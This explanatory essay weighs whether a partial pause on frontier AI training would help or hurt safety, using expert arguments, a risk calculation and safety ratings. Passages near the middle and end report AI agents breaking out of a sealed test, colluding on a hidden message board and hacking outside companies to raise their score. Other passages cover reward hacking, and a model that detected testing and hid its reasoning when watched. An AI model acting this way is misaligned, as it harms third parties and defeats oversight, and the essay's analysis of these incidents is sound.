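# Would a partial pause on frontier AI training help or hurt safety, given who would end up in the lead?

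## What a partial pause is

A partial pause on frontier AI training is a halt or slowdown that applies to only some of the developers, countries or kinds of work involved in building the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These systems are called frontier AI, and the few companies that train them are called frontier developers. Supporters of a pause want time for research on how to control the systems and for governments to write rules. Many opponents share the supporters' fears but object that the developers who care most about the risks are the most likely to stop, so a pause that leaves others free to continue may give the lead to people who care less.

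### How companies build frontier models

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. During pretraining, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage, and the one in which the model develops its basic abilities. It occupies data centres full of specialised chips for weeks or months. Many proposals for a pause would limit the computing power, or "compute", used in this stage.

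In post-training, the next stage, the developer trains the model further on selected examples and tasks, teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and connects it to tools such as a web browser. Researchers can also get better results from a finished model without another large training run, for instance by having it reason in steps before it answers. They also look for better algorithms, which yield more capability from the same compute. A rule against large pretraining runs therefore slows only part of the progress.

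At the end of 2026, the main American frontier developers are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which now contains Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are close behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The commercial stakes are large, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public that month, which UA.News calls the largest such offering in history.

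### Why some people want to slow down

One fear is loss of control. Researchers have no reliable way to make a capable model pursue the goals its developers intended, a problem they call alignment. An incident in July 2026 made the fear more concrete. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) broke out of a sealed system during a cybersecurity test and got onto the internet. They then hacked Hugging Face, Modal Labs and possibly other companies to raise their score on the test. The damage was small, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried about what a more capable group of agents with the same flaws might do.

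Misuse is a separate danger because a malicious person can do harm even with a model that follows instructions. A model that can find security flaws in software or explain a laboratory procedure can help someone attack a computer network or build a biological weapon, unless its developer has added working safeguards.

Developers also use AI to speed up AI research. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, defines full recursive self-improvement as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. Amodei writes that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry, while *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, describes it as not yet possible. They seem to differ mainly because Amodei counts models that help build their successors, while the stricter definition requires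 a model to do the whole job alone. Under either definition, people who want a slowdown fear that capabilities will improve faster than anyone can learn to control them.

Calls to slow down became prominent in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has since gathered 31,810 signatures. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be verifiable and cover "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. On 28 July 2026 employees of the frontier developers published a more cautious statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement asked the US government to support an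 international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further, calling on the developers to coordinate on pacing themselves in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). By December the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly arguing for limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders proposed a cap on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Federal legislation had largely stalled (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), though Democrats, whose leaders want a bill, were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January.

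The share of staff who signed the July letter varied widely between companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, reproduces a tally in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) showing that 546 people at Anthropic signed, or 9.8% of its staff as listed on LinkedIn, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. He found SpaceX conspicuously missing. This is weak evidence about how careful each company is, because the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, and signing a request to Washington is easy. Still, it fits the idea that support for a slowdown is strongest at some companies and nearly absent at others.

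### The kinds of pause

People who argue about a pause often mean different things by the word. In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, but they could not agree on what a pause was, according to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023). David Manheim, a participant who favoured a pause, came away thinking that many opponents had argued against something that supporters of a pause did not want either. The most important distinction for who ends up in the lead is whom the pause binds.

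A global pause binds every country and developer able to train frontier systems. No such pause has happened. The signers of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence came close to asking for one. They want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support for going ahead. The ban would cover only that class of future system, not other frontier training. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that over 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates. The participants in West's debate roughly agreed on what a successful pause would need. Governments would ban models above some level of training compute, track high-performance chips at home to catch violators, and refuse to export such chips to countries that didn't join.

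A partial pause leaves some developers, countries or kinds of work unrestricted. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026). If passed, the bill would bind developers in the United States but would not by itself stop anyone in China.

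A unilateral pause is a partial pause that one company or country makes without agreement from its rivals. Anthropic made one when it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. OpenAI had halted training of its most capable models in September, and *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) quotes it as saying this came at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic's delay is also partial because smaller-scale research continued inside the company, according to UA.News. Some people propose a conditional unilateral pause, which ends after a set time or test if rivals do not follow. Anthropic's delay does not depend on what rivals do; Amodei has said he will extend it if security has not improved enough by January.

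Pacing means running frontier research below full speed without stopping it. For example, Lotz reports that after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Releases continue in the meantime, and Anthropic released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November.

The distinction between pacing and a pause is unclear. Amodei announced the six-week delay as pacing, while StanislavKrym wrote in a headline about the same announcement that pretraining "is paused". People arguing about a pause also confuse partial and global pauses. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which is an objection to a partial pause. Mowshowitz complains in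 *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei has not said whether he would want an indefinite pause including all the relevant parties.

Pauses also differ in what ends them. Alexander sorts the 2023 proposals into a simple pause of fixed length, a "surgical" one that the leading developers save for just before AI becomes dangerous, a regulatory one that lasts until a competent agency exists, and a total stop. He leans toward short, carefully tailored pauses. He puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thinks a century without advanced AI carries a more than 50% chance of catastrophe or serious decline from other causes. A pause can also begin with a test instead of a date. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes this and cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that developers should pause if they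 detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Most of that agreement depends on the word "sufficiently", which leaves the threshold open.

### Karnofsky's list

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, gave the clearest early treatment of partial pauses in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on roughly the path they were then following. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, there would be a global pause backed by regulation. It would cover general improvements in AI capability, the algorithmic advances that feed them, and the production of more hardware for large training runs. The pause would lift when developers could show how to go a little further with negligible catastrophic risk, then return before the next risky step. He thought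 this cycle might reasonably last for decades.

But he doubted that campaigning for a pause would produce that one. He described four lesser outcomes:

- Some countries impose a pause and others do not, and many researchers move to the countries without one to keep scaling up AI there.
- Governments temporarily ban large training runs but leave post-training, algorithms and chip production alone. Unused computing power and methods pile up, which Alexander and others call a compute overhang. Once the ban ends, or someone finds a way of scaling that it does not technically cover, progress could be much faster than it would otherwise have been, with a more intense international race.
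- Governments write rules so weak or so full of loopholes that they work as an honour system. People who worry about the risks drop out of AI development, people who worry less race ahead, and protective measures fall further behind capabilities.
- Governments make no rule, or aim it at the wrong target, for instance by restricting the release of language models but not their training. The worried drop out anyway, with the same result.

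Karnofsky found it hard to say whether pauses like these would be good, and he judged two cases differently. In the first, the US Congress passes a moratorium on training runs that use more compute than the best existing models did. It has broad public support, and the implicit intention is to keep it until there is a convincing scientific way to bound the risks. He thought, with "very low confidence", that this would probably be good, even if enforcement at home began weakly, nobody had made progress on enforcement abroad, and the law did nothing about hardware, algorithms or post-training. In the second, a president pauses scaling through executive orders that the next party in power will probably overturn, with spotty enforcement and no effect on hardware or algorithms. He guessed that this pause would be bad.

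The two cases share most of their defects. Both leave chips and algorithms unrestricted, and both may be poorly enforced. They differ in political staying power. Karnofsky likes the law because it would show other countries how seriously Americans took the threat, which might lead to better enforcement. His favourable verdict therefore depends on how he expects other governments to respond. Someone who expects them to treat an American moratorium as a chance to catch up has little reason to agree with him.

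He also disclosed that, through his wife, the president of Anthropic, he had a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A moratorium would presumably have cost both companies money, so his favourable comments about one went against his financial interest. The compromise he preferred, responsible scaling policies, conflicted less with that interest, and at least one reader asked in the comments whether it had influenced him. Under such a policy, a developer publishes the safeguards it must have in place before it trains or releases more capable models. His stated reason for favouring these policies was that people who find the risks far-fetched, people who expect safety research to keep up, and people who mostly want the United States to stay ahead could all agree to pause under specified conditions. He added that the policies would not be enough without regulation, which should almost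 certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves.

The pauses developers have made since differ from both of his test cases. In 2026, individual companies paused without any law requiring them to. The closest match on his list is the honour system, in which developers stop only if they choose to.

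## The argument that a partial pause puts less careful developers ahead

When stopping is voluntary, the developers that keep going tend to be the ones that worry less. In an October 2023 comment on Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready*, Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, said that the three leading teams seemed to take the risks very seriously. He evidently meant OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He thought that changing this might be a very bad idea, and that whether a partial pause did good would depend partly on whether it put people who were more concerned about safety or less in the lead.

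With the implicit steps filled in, the argument has six premises:

1. The developers now in the lead take catastrophic risk seriously.
2. How careful the leading developer is affects how likely a catastrophe is.
3. A partial pause mainly stops the careful developers.
4. Their lead shrinks during the pause.
5. The developers who overtake them care less about the risks.
6. The safety work that the pause allows does not make up for the change of leader.

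If all six hold, a partial pause makes a catastrophe more likely. For the argument to work, the present leaders only have to be more careful than whoever would replace them. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that he did not trust the leaders' professed concern. Herd agreed that the leaders weren't completely trustworthy, but asked whether Miller expected better or worse teams to be in front after a partial pause.

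Herd also argued that the leader's care matters because a solution to the alignment problem does no good if the leading developer finds it too expensive to use, as safety methods can be. On this view, a pause could produce better safety research and still end badly if the new leader ignores the results.

He did not claim that all the premises were true. The case for worrying about misaligned AI seemed strong to him, so he thought more people might accept it as it spread, possibly including those who would overtake the current leaders. He expected a partial pause to do net harm if concern failed to spread, for instance because opinion on AI risk polarised. He couldn't tell which would happen, so he was highly unsure whether a pause would be good. He still favoured building the mechanisms and political will for one, and in the meantime he wanted voluntary responsible scaling policies and government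 funding for safety research.

### Other versions of the argument

Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* calls this argument "burning timeline in a race" and gives two versions. In the first, America pauses and China doesn't, and when the pause ends, nothing has changed except that China has caught up. In the second, the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, so unless governments can enforce the pause on everyone else, it hurts those companies for no gain.

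The argument has one form about companies and another about countries. If only some companies choose to pause, there is reason to expect a less careful leader, since willingness to stop is itself a sign of care. If American law stops every American developer, careful and careless developers stop together, so the argument needs a separate claim that Chinese developers would be less careful.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who took part in the 2023 debate, told Alexander by email that most of his concern about China was about coordination, rather than worse values or less safe laboratories. He wanted the leading laboratories to be on friendly terms so that they could coordinate and avoid racing near the end, and he thought this would be easier if there were few of them, all in the West. If he is right, a pause that lets China catch up could do harm even if Chinese developers were as careful as American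 ones. He also worried that the United States might notice China catching up and end the pause early, releasing the compute overhang that had built up.

Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, made a more detailed case in the same debate. She thought a pause binding every country was very unlikely, because each government would stand to gain economically and militarily by refusing to sign or by cheating. She therefore asked what would happen if one or more Western countries paused while others carried on. Alexander quotes her ten predictions, and several of them concern who would end up ahead:

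- Governments outside the pause would encourage investment in AI to leap ahead while they had the chance.
- The least safety-conscious researchers would go to work for laboratories based in those countries, perhaps remotely.
- Illegal laboratories would appear inside the pausing countries, using hardware abroad, and would presumably put much less emphasis on safety than legal ones.
- Progress elsewhere would set a deadline by which the pause had to end. As rivals caught up, political pressure would make it hard to lift the pause gradually.

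Belrose bases these predictions on how people and governments have behaved before, and she grants that some are probably wrong. Her prediction about researchers adds a reason, missing from Herd's comment, why a developer outside the pause could become less careful, which is that the people who join it are the ones who objected to stopping. She also thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in capability, so a hurried restart would be dangerous even if the careful developers were still in the lead. She predicts that alignment research would stall during a pause.

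By 2026 Anthropic, a frontier developer, was making this argument about itself. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the company's statement in *When AI builds itself* that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up, and said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Five months later it delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks without any such agreement. The delay is consistent with the argument if six weeks is too short to change who leads. In that case, the argument limits how long a developer can stop alone but does not rule out stopping.

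The argument is now common well beyond Anthropic. After the Hugging Face incident, Fortune cited experts who said that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, and that the labs wanted government-backed rules binding all of them at once. Axios found that American labs and policymakers had the same fear about China. *If ‘bad guys’ don't pause, do you?* (Remmelt, 2026) presents similar reasoning as the premises of an imaginary company policy, one of which is that developers who fall behind can no longer try to make the most advanced AI safer.

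### A break-even calculation

Most of these writers give the direction of each effect but not its size. A small calculation, using only invented numbers, illustrates how the effects combine.

Suppose a careful developer and a less careful rival are each trying to build an AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and whoever gets there first settles the outcome. Let p be the chance that the careful developer arrives first. Let c be the risk of catastrophe if it does, and d the risk if the rival does. The total risk is

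p × c + (1 − p) × d

If p = 0.8, c = 20% and d = 40% without a pause, the careful developer contributes 16 percentage points (0.8 × 20%) and the rival contributes 8 (0.2 × 40%), for a total of 24%.

Suppose the careful developer pauses and uses the time to cut its own risk to 15%, while the rival carries on as before. The total risk becomes 40% − (25% × p), which is below 24% only if p stays above 0.64. If the pause reduces p from 0.8 to 0.7, the total falls to 22.5%. If it reduces p to 0.5, the total rises to 27.5%, even though the careful developer's own system is safer than it would have been.

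The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| What happens | Total risk without a pause | The pause helps only if p stays above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful developer's risk falls from 20% to 15%; rival's stays at 40% | 24% | 0.64 |
| The same, but the rival's risk is 25% throughout | 21% | 0.40 |
| Careful developer's risk falls to 15%; growing concern cuts the rival's from 40% to 30% | 24% | 0.40 |
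| Careful developer's risk falls to 15%; a fiercer race raises the rival's from 40% to 50% | 24% | 0.74 |
| A sudden restart raises the careful developer's risk from 20% to 25%; rival's stays at 40% | 24% | No value of p is high enough |

If the pause leaves the rival's risk unchanged, it does no harm as long as the careful developer keeps at least gap ÷ (gap + gain) of its original chance of arriving first. The gap is d − c before the pause, and the gain is the number of points by which the pause lowers c. In the first row, the gap is 20 points and the gain is 5, so the careful developer must keep 20/25, or 80%, of its original 0.8 chance, which is 0.64. If the rival's risk is 25%, the gap is only 5 points, and the careful developer can lose half its chance of arriving first before the pause does harm.

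The risk of a partial pause depends on both how much of their lead the pausing developers lose and how much less careful their rivals are. Giving up much of a lead matters little if the rival is nearly as careful, but giving up even a little to a reckless rival can outweigh useful safety work. Someone who thinks all frontier developers are about equally careless should worry little about who ends up in front and welcome almost any pause that makes one of them safer. People who believe some developers are much more careful than others have the best reason to oppose a partial pause.

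The row with growing concern corresponds to Herd's hope that both the rival and the careful developer become safer during the pause. If concern spread far enough to cut the rival's risk from 40% to just under 24%, the pause would help even if the careful developer was certain to lose. Karnofsky's guarded support for an American moratorium rests on a similar hope about other countries. The last row corresponds to Belrose's worry about a hurried restart, which would do harm even if the careful developer kept the lead.

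### When arriving first does not settle the outcome

The calculation assumes that once one developer wins, the other poses no danger. But a careless developer who comes second may still build a dangerous system. If both eventually build their systems, with independent risks of 20% and 40%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 52%. A pause that cuts the careful developer's risk to 15% lowers this to 49%, whatever happens to p. The pause can't backfire by changing who finishes first, because the order no longer affects the total risk. But it also achieves little, because most of the risk comes from the rival, and the pause doesn't reduce that.

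*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this in much more detail. A leading country and a follower six months behind both pass through a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get through it. Each month carries some risk, which rises with capability and the speed of progress and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. The follower accumulates that knowledge half as fast as the leader, so it is in effect the less careful developer.

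In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause by the leader, with the freed computing power going into safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29% if the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. If the follower's programme runs to completion regardless, the same pause cuts it only from 99% to 94%. Most of the pause's benefit therefore depends on the leader being able to protect the world afterwards. The figures are illustrative, not forecasts, and Gan takes several inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios.

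The favourable figure of 29% also assumes that the leader still finishes first. The pause ends exactly when the follower catches up, and the leader then pulls ahead again because, at equal capability, the follower's own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's speed. This keeps p at 1 in the simple calculation, so the outcome at the centre of Herd's argument never occurs. The result offers little reassurance to anyone who expects the follower to be a closer match.

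Gan's results do support the view that the follower's care matters. With both programmes running to completion, the leader's pause barely helps when the follower learns about safety half as fast. If the follower learns as fast as the leader, the pause lowers the risk from 94% to 62%. If the follower keeps its slower programme but also adopts half of what the leader discovers, the risk falls from 94% to 47%. A pause therefore helps much more if the leader's findings reach the follower and the follower is willing to use them.

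Some ways of slowing down do worse than racing in the same model. One rule slows the leader just enough to keep its monthly risk under a ceiling. This lowers the chance that the leader, considered alone, causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But with a follower racing behind it, the global risk rises from 80% to 97%, even when the first arrival ends the danger. Another rule makes the leader's researchers work with an AI system that is some months old, much like a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait, and it raises the global risk from 80% to 87%. Both rules slow the leader late in the period, when capability is highest, which lets the follower catch up to a nearly equal system with less safety knowledge. The follower never overtakes the leader in these cases, so a partial slowdown can apparently backfire just by letting a careless rival get close, and the argument may not require the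 leader to lose its lead.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the first developer to reach AGI is less likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate everyone else, than supporters of racing often claim. Rivals can attack a leader that rushes ahead, or threaten to. They can also steal its model weights or train their own systems on its outputs. Rapid self-improvement by AI might still create a decisive lead, but the paper argues that such fast and careless development would also raise the chance that no human ends up in control.

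If no developer gains a decisive advantage, losing first place is less harmful, so a pause has a smaller downside. But a careful leader also can't use first place to stop a careless developer, and its own restraint protects the world from only one source of danger. In a related observation, Axios notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download, put advanced capabilities beyond the control of any single company or government.

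### Where critics disagree

Miller rejects the premise that the current leading developers take the risks seriously. Others accept it, at least for the sake of argument, but dispute another step in the reasoning.

The argument assumes that the leader's care matters, which is true only if alignment is difficult but achievable with extra effort. If alignment were very easy, even a careless developer would probably succeed, since careless developers don't want to lose control of their systems either. If it were hopeless, a careful developer would fail too. People who disagree about how difficult alignment is will therefore disagree about how much difference the leader's care can make.

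Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, build a model in which the leader's identity does not affect the danger. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate. The risk depends on how far the more capable firm's system is above that threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough, the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits until either safety or its rival catches up. The rival races while it is behind. Once it catches up, it has the same reason to stop as the leader, and both pause unless they are already too far above the threshold. At low risk both firms race, and at intermediate risk either pattern can persist.

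In this model, the leader's pause keeps the frontier from advancing until the follower catches up, and the follower's catching up does not in itself make anything worse. The model shows that a profit-seeking leader can have reason to pause while its rival is still racing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the two firms have identical incentives, however, so the result is not evidence that real developers are equally careful. They also find that pausing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress for a while, because a firm that breaks the pause can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

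The argument assumes that a partial pause binds mainly careful developers, which is largely untrue of the moratorium Karnofsky prefers. A law binds every developer in the country, including those that would never have paused voluntarily. It would favor less careful developers only if they were in other countries, or if enforcement were so weak that compliance was effectively optional. The argument is therefore most convincing against unilateral pauses by single companies, and less convincing against national laws.

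Gan and Alexander both accept that a lead shrinks during a pause but doubt that a short pause must eliminate it. In Gan's model, a leader six months ahead can pause for 12 months before the follower catches up, because part of the follower's progress comes from learning what the leader already knows, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes. Alexander thought in 2023 that it might not be hard to design a pause that kept the West ahead, since China had so far only copied American advances. He added that it was not yet clear whether China could do original work at the frontier.

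Felstead questions the premise that the developers who overtake will be less careful. Each frontier laboratory might believe that it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, but they cannot all be right. A developer's opinion that its rivals are less careful is therefore poor evidence for the premise, especially since the conclusion suits its commercial interests. Felstead still agrees that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish little, and argues for a collective, verified pause.

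Alexander thinks the time gained can sometimes be worth it. He would consider a strong pause if other countries joined, and otherwise a weaker one designed not to put America behind hostile countries. He also notes that China's possible refusal is no reason to avoid negotiating. A government can open talks on a pause and sign only if enough others agree, and its developers lose none of their lead during the talks.

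## How careful the present leaders are, and what their care is worth

The three companies Herd had in mind in 2023 still lead at the end of 2026, though which of them is first keeps changing. In mid-November, Mowshowitz judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 the best bet for the hardest tasks (*AI #194*). In *AI #196*, he noted remarkably positive feedback on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. By early December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the newest frontier model, though he wrote in *AI #197* that he still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5.

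Who would replace a leader depends on who pauses. If Anthropic stops alone, OpenAI and Google are best placed to pass it. Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers and the makers of openly released models become likely successors only if all three leaders pause.

### What outside raters found

The most detailed comparison of these companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators of safety practice in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They worked from public documents, benchmark results and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Each reviewer chose their own weights and graded the companies against an absolute standard, from A (4 points) to F (0 points). The institute then averaged the grades.

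The top three scores in the table come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the xAI and DeepSeek scores from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, and the list of companies that did not answer from NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

| Place | Company | Overall grade | Answered the questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
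| 2 | OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Yes |
| 4 | Meta | Pass | Yes |
| 5 | Z.ai (China) | Pass | Yes |
| 6 | Alibaba Cloud (China) | Pass | No |
| 7 | xAI | F (0.65) | No |
| 8 | DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | No |
| 9 | Mistral (France) | F | No |

Anthropic is 2.01 points ahead of xAI, about half the scale, but only 0.65 points ahead of Google DeepMind. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking a breach of its own danger thresholds to a decision about release. None of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework, and the reviewers attributed much of these companies' ratings to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own choices. They wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI. Meta had published a framework with provisions on loss of control,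 but it was also enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

So the leaders do score higher than their likely successors, but I would be slow to infer a difference in catastrophic risk from these grades. The domain closest to that question is existential safety, where no company scored above a C- and most got a D or below. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the three leaders each got a D in that domain and the other five companies each got an F. Much of the leaders' overall advantage comes from areas like transparency and governance, which may make a catastrophe less likely but don't amount to a working plan for controlling a very capable system.

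All three companies with failing grades ignored the questionnaire, so the reviewers had less evidence about them. Not answering is itself a bad sign, but it makes it hard to tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its approach, which is to release models that anyone can download and modify.

The order below the top three is also unstable. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth (Fortune, 2025) to seventh. Anyone who had designed a year-long pause around which follower was more careful would have had to revise it within seven months.

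The Future of Life Institute is also a campaigner, and published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Its campaigning probably lowers every company's grade more than it changes their ranking, although it could favour companies whose leaders talk about catastrophe in the same terms. The reviewers considered nothing later than 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the July attack on Hugging Face, the training halts that followed or Anthropic's delay in November.

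Another kind of evidence comes from testing the models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, which Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this least, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%, and open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, were among the worst.

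This gap looks much larger than the one in the index, but Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok, at 62.8%. Google's newer and stronger Gemini 4 Argon did best on another test, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Attackers got through within 15 attempts only 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open Nvidia model. The results evidently depend a lot on which of a company's models Gray Swan tested. They also measure how well the developer trained the model, and a company may have commercial reasons to do that well, since customers dislike agents that cheat. A low rate of reward hacking does not show whether the company would stop training if it had to.

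### What the leaders have promised

A published promise to stop would be more direct evidence, but the leaders weakened theirs during 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

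The reasoning behind the condition is close to Herd's. But the American frontier companies are usually only months apart, so the condition for pausing may almost never hold, depending on what counts as a significant lead. A company that sets this condition has in effect told its rivals that it won't stop alone in a close race, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

The new policy relies more on published risk reports and a list of safety goals with target dates. One goal, for the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) that did at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's paid bug-hunting programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. I take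 this as real evidence of effort, but the goals are not a substitute for the old pledge, because Anthropic sets them, decides whether it has met them and can change the ones it hasn't.

In 2023 Karnofsky preferred responsible scaling policies to a partial pause. He thinks the new version still does most of what such policies were for, including pushing a company to develop safeguards and building agreement about the risks. But it no longer binds the company. If the people who want to release a model also decide whether the argument for its safety is good enough, they can usually persuade themselves that it is when enough money depends on it.

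Rodriguez (2026), in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a 2025 update to OpenAI's safety framework that allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system eroding before governments had replaced it.

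Clauses of this kind complicate the argument against a partial pause, which depends on the leader's care staying fixed unless someone else takes over. If a leader will lower its standards once a careless rival releases something dangerous, some of that care disappears as soon as the rival gets close, even while the leader is still ahead. This gives the leader another reason not to let rivals catch up, but it also means that a small lead preserves less of that care than Herd hoped.

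Companies also publish different safety documents for different readers. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic in October for writing a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its scaling policy, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that Anthropic will file one document for the law and keep another for real use if it has to. He doubts that anyone could design a mandatory risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. This is a reason not to rank companies by their published policies, because a careless developer with good lawyers could produce a policy that reads much like a careful one's.

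System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, are harder to dismiss because they often contain facts that embarrass the company. Mowshowitz says the same of the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and sometimes Google. But disclosing a problem doesn't always change what a company does next. According to Rodriguez, testers who examined GPT-6 Astra before its release in September found that about half the time it could detect that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had told the company they could not determine whether it was safe.

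### Would any of them stop?

Miller had made a stronger objection in 2023. He thought the leading companies paid lip service to safety and hired safety researchers to make their work look responsible, and he saw no evidence that they would stop developing advanced AI however dangerous it began to look. He thought the worst possible leader was a competent, well-funded company full of idealistic people that did not really care about extinction, and that OpenAI fitted this description best. Herd found this too pessimistic, citing concerns that Sam Altman had expressed in public years before he ran OpenAI.

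Taken literally, Miller's prediction has held up poorly, since both OpenAI and Anthropic held back training in 2026. But neither case shows what a company would do if safety required a year without a new model, or if a rival were about to take its customers. The broader worry, that companies will give in to commercial pressure whenever the stakes are high enough, is still untested.

The year's accidents gave him more support. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another during its cybersecurity test, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find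 out how the test's scoring program worked.

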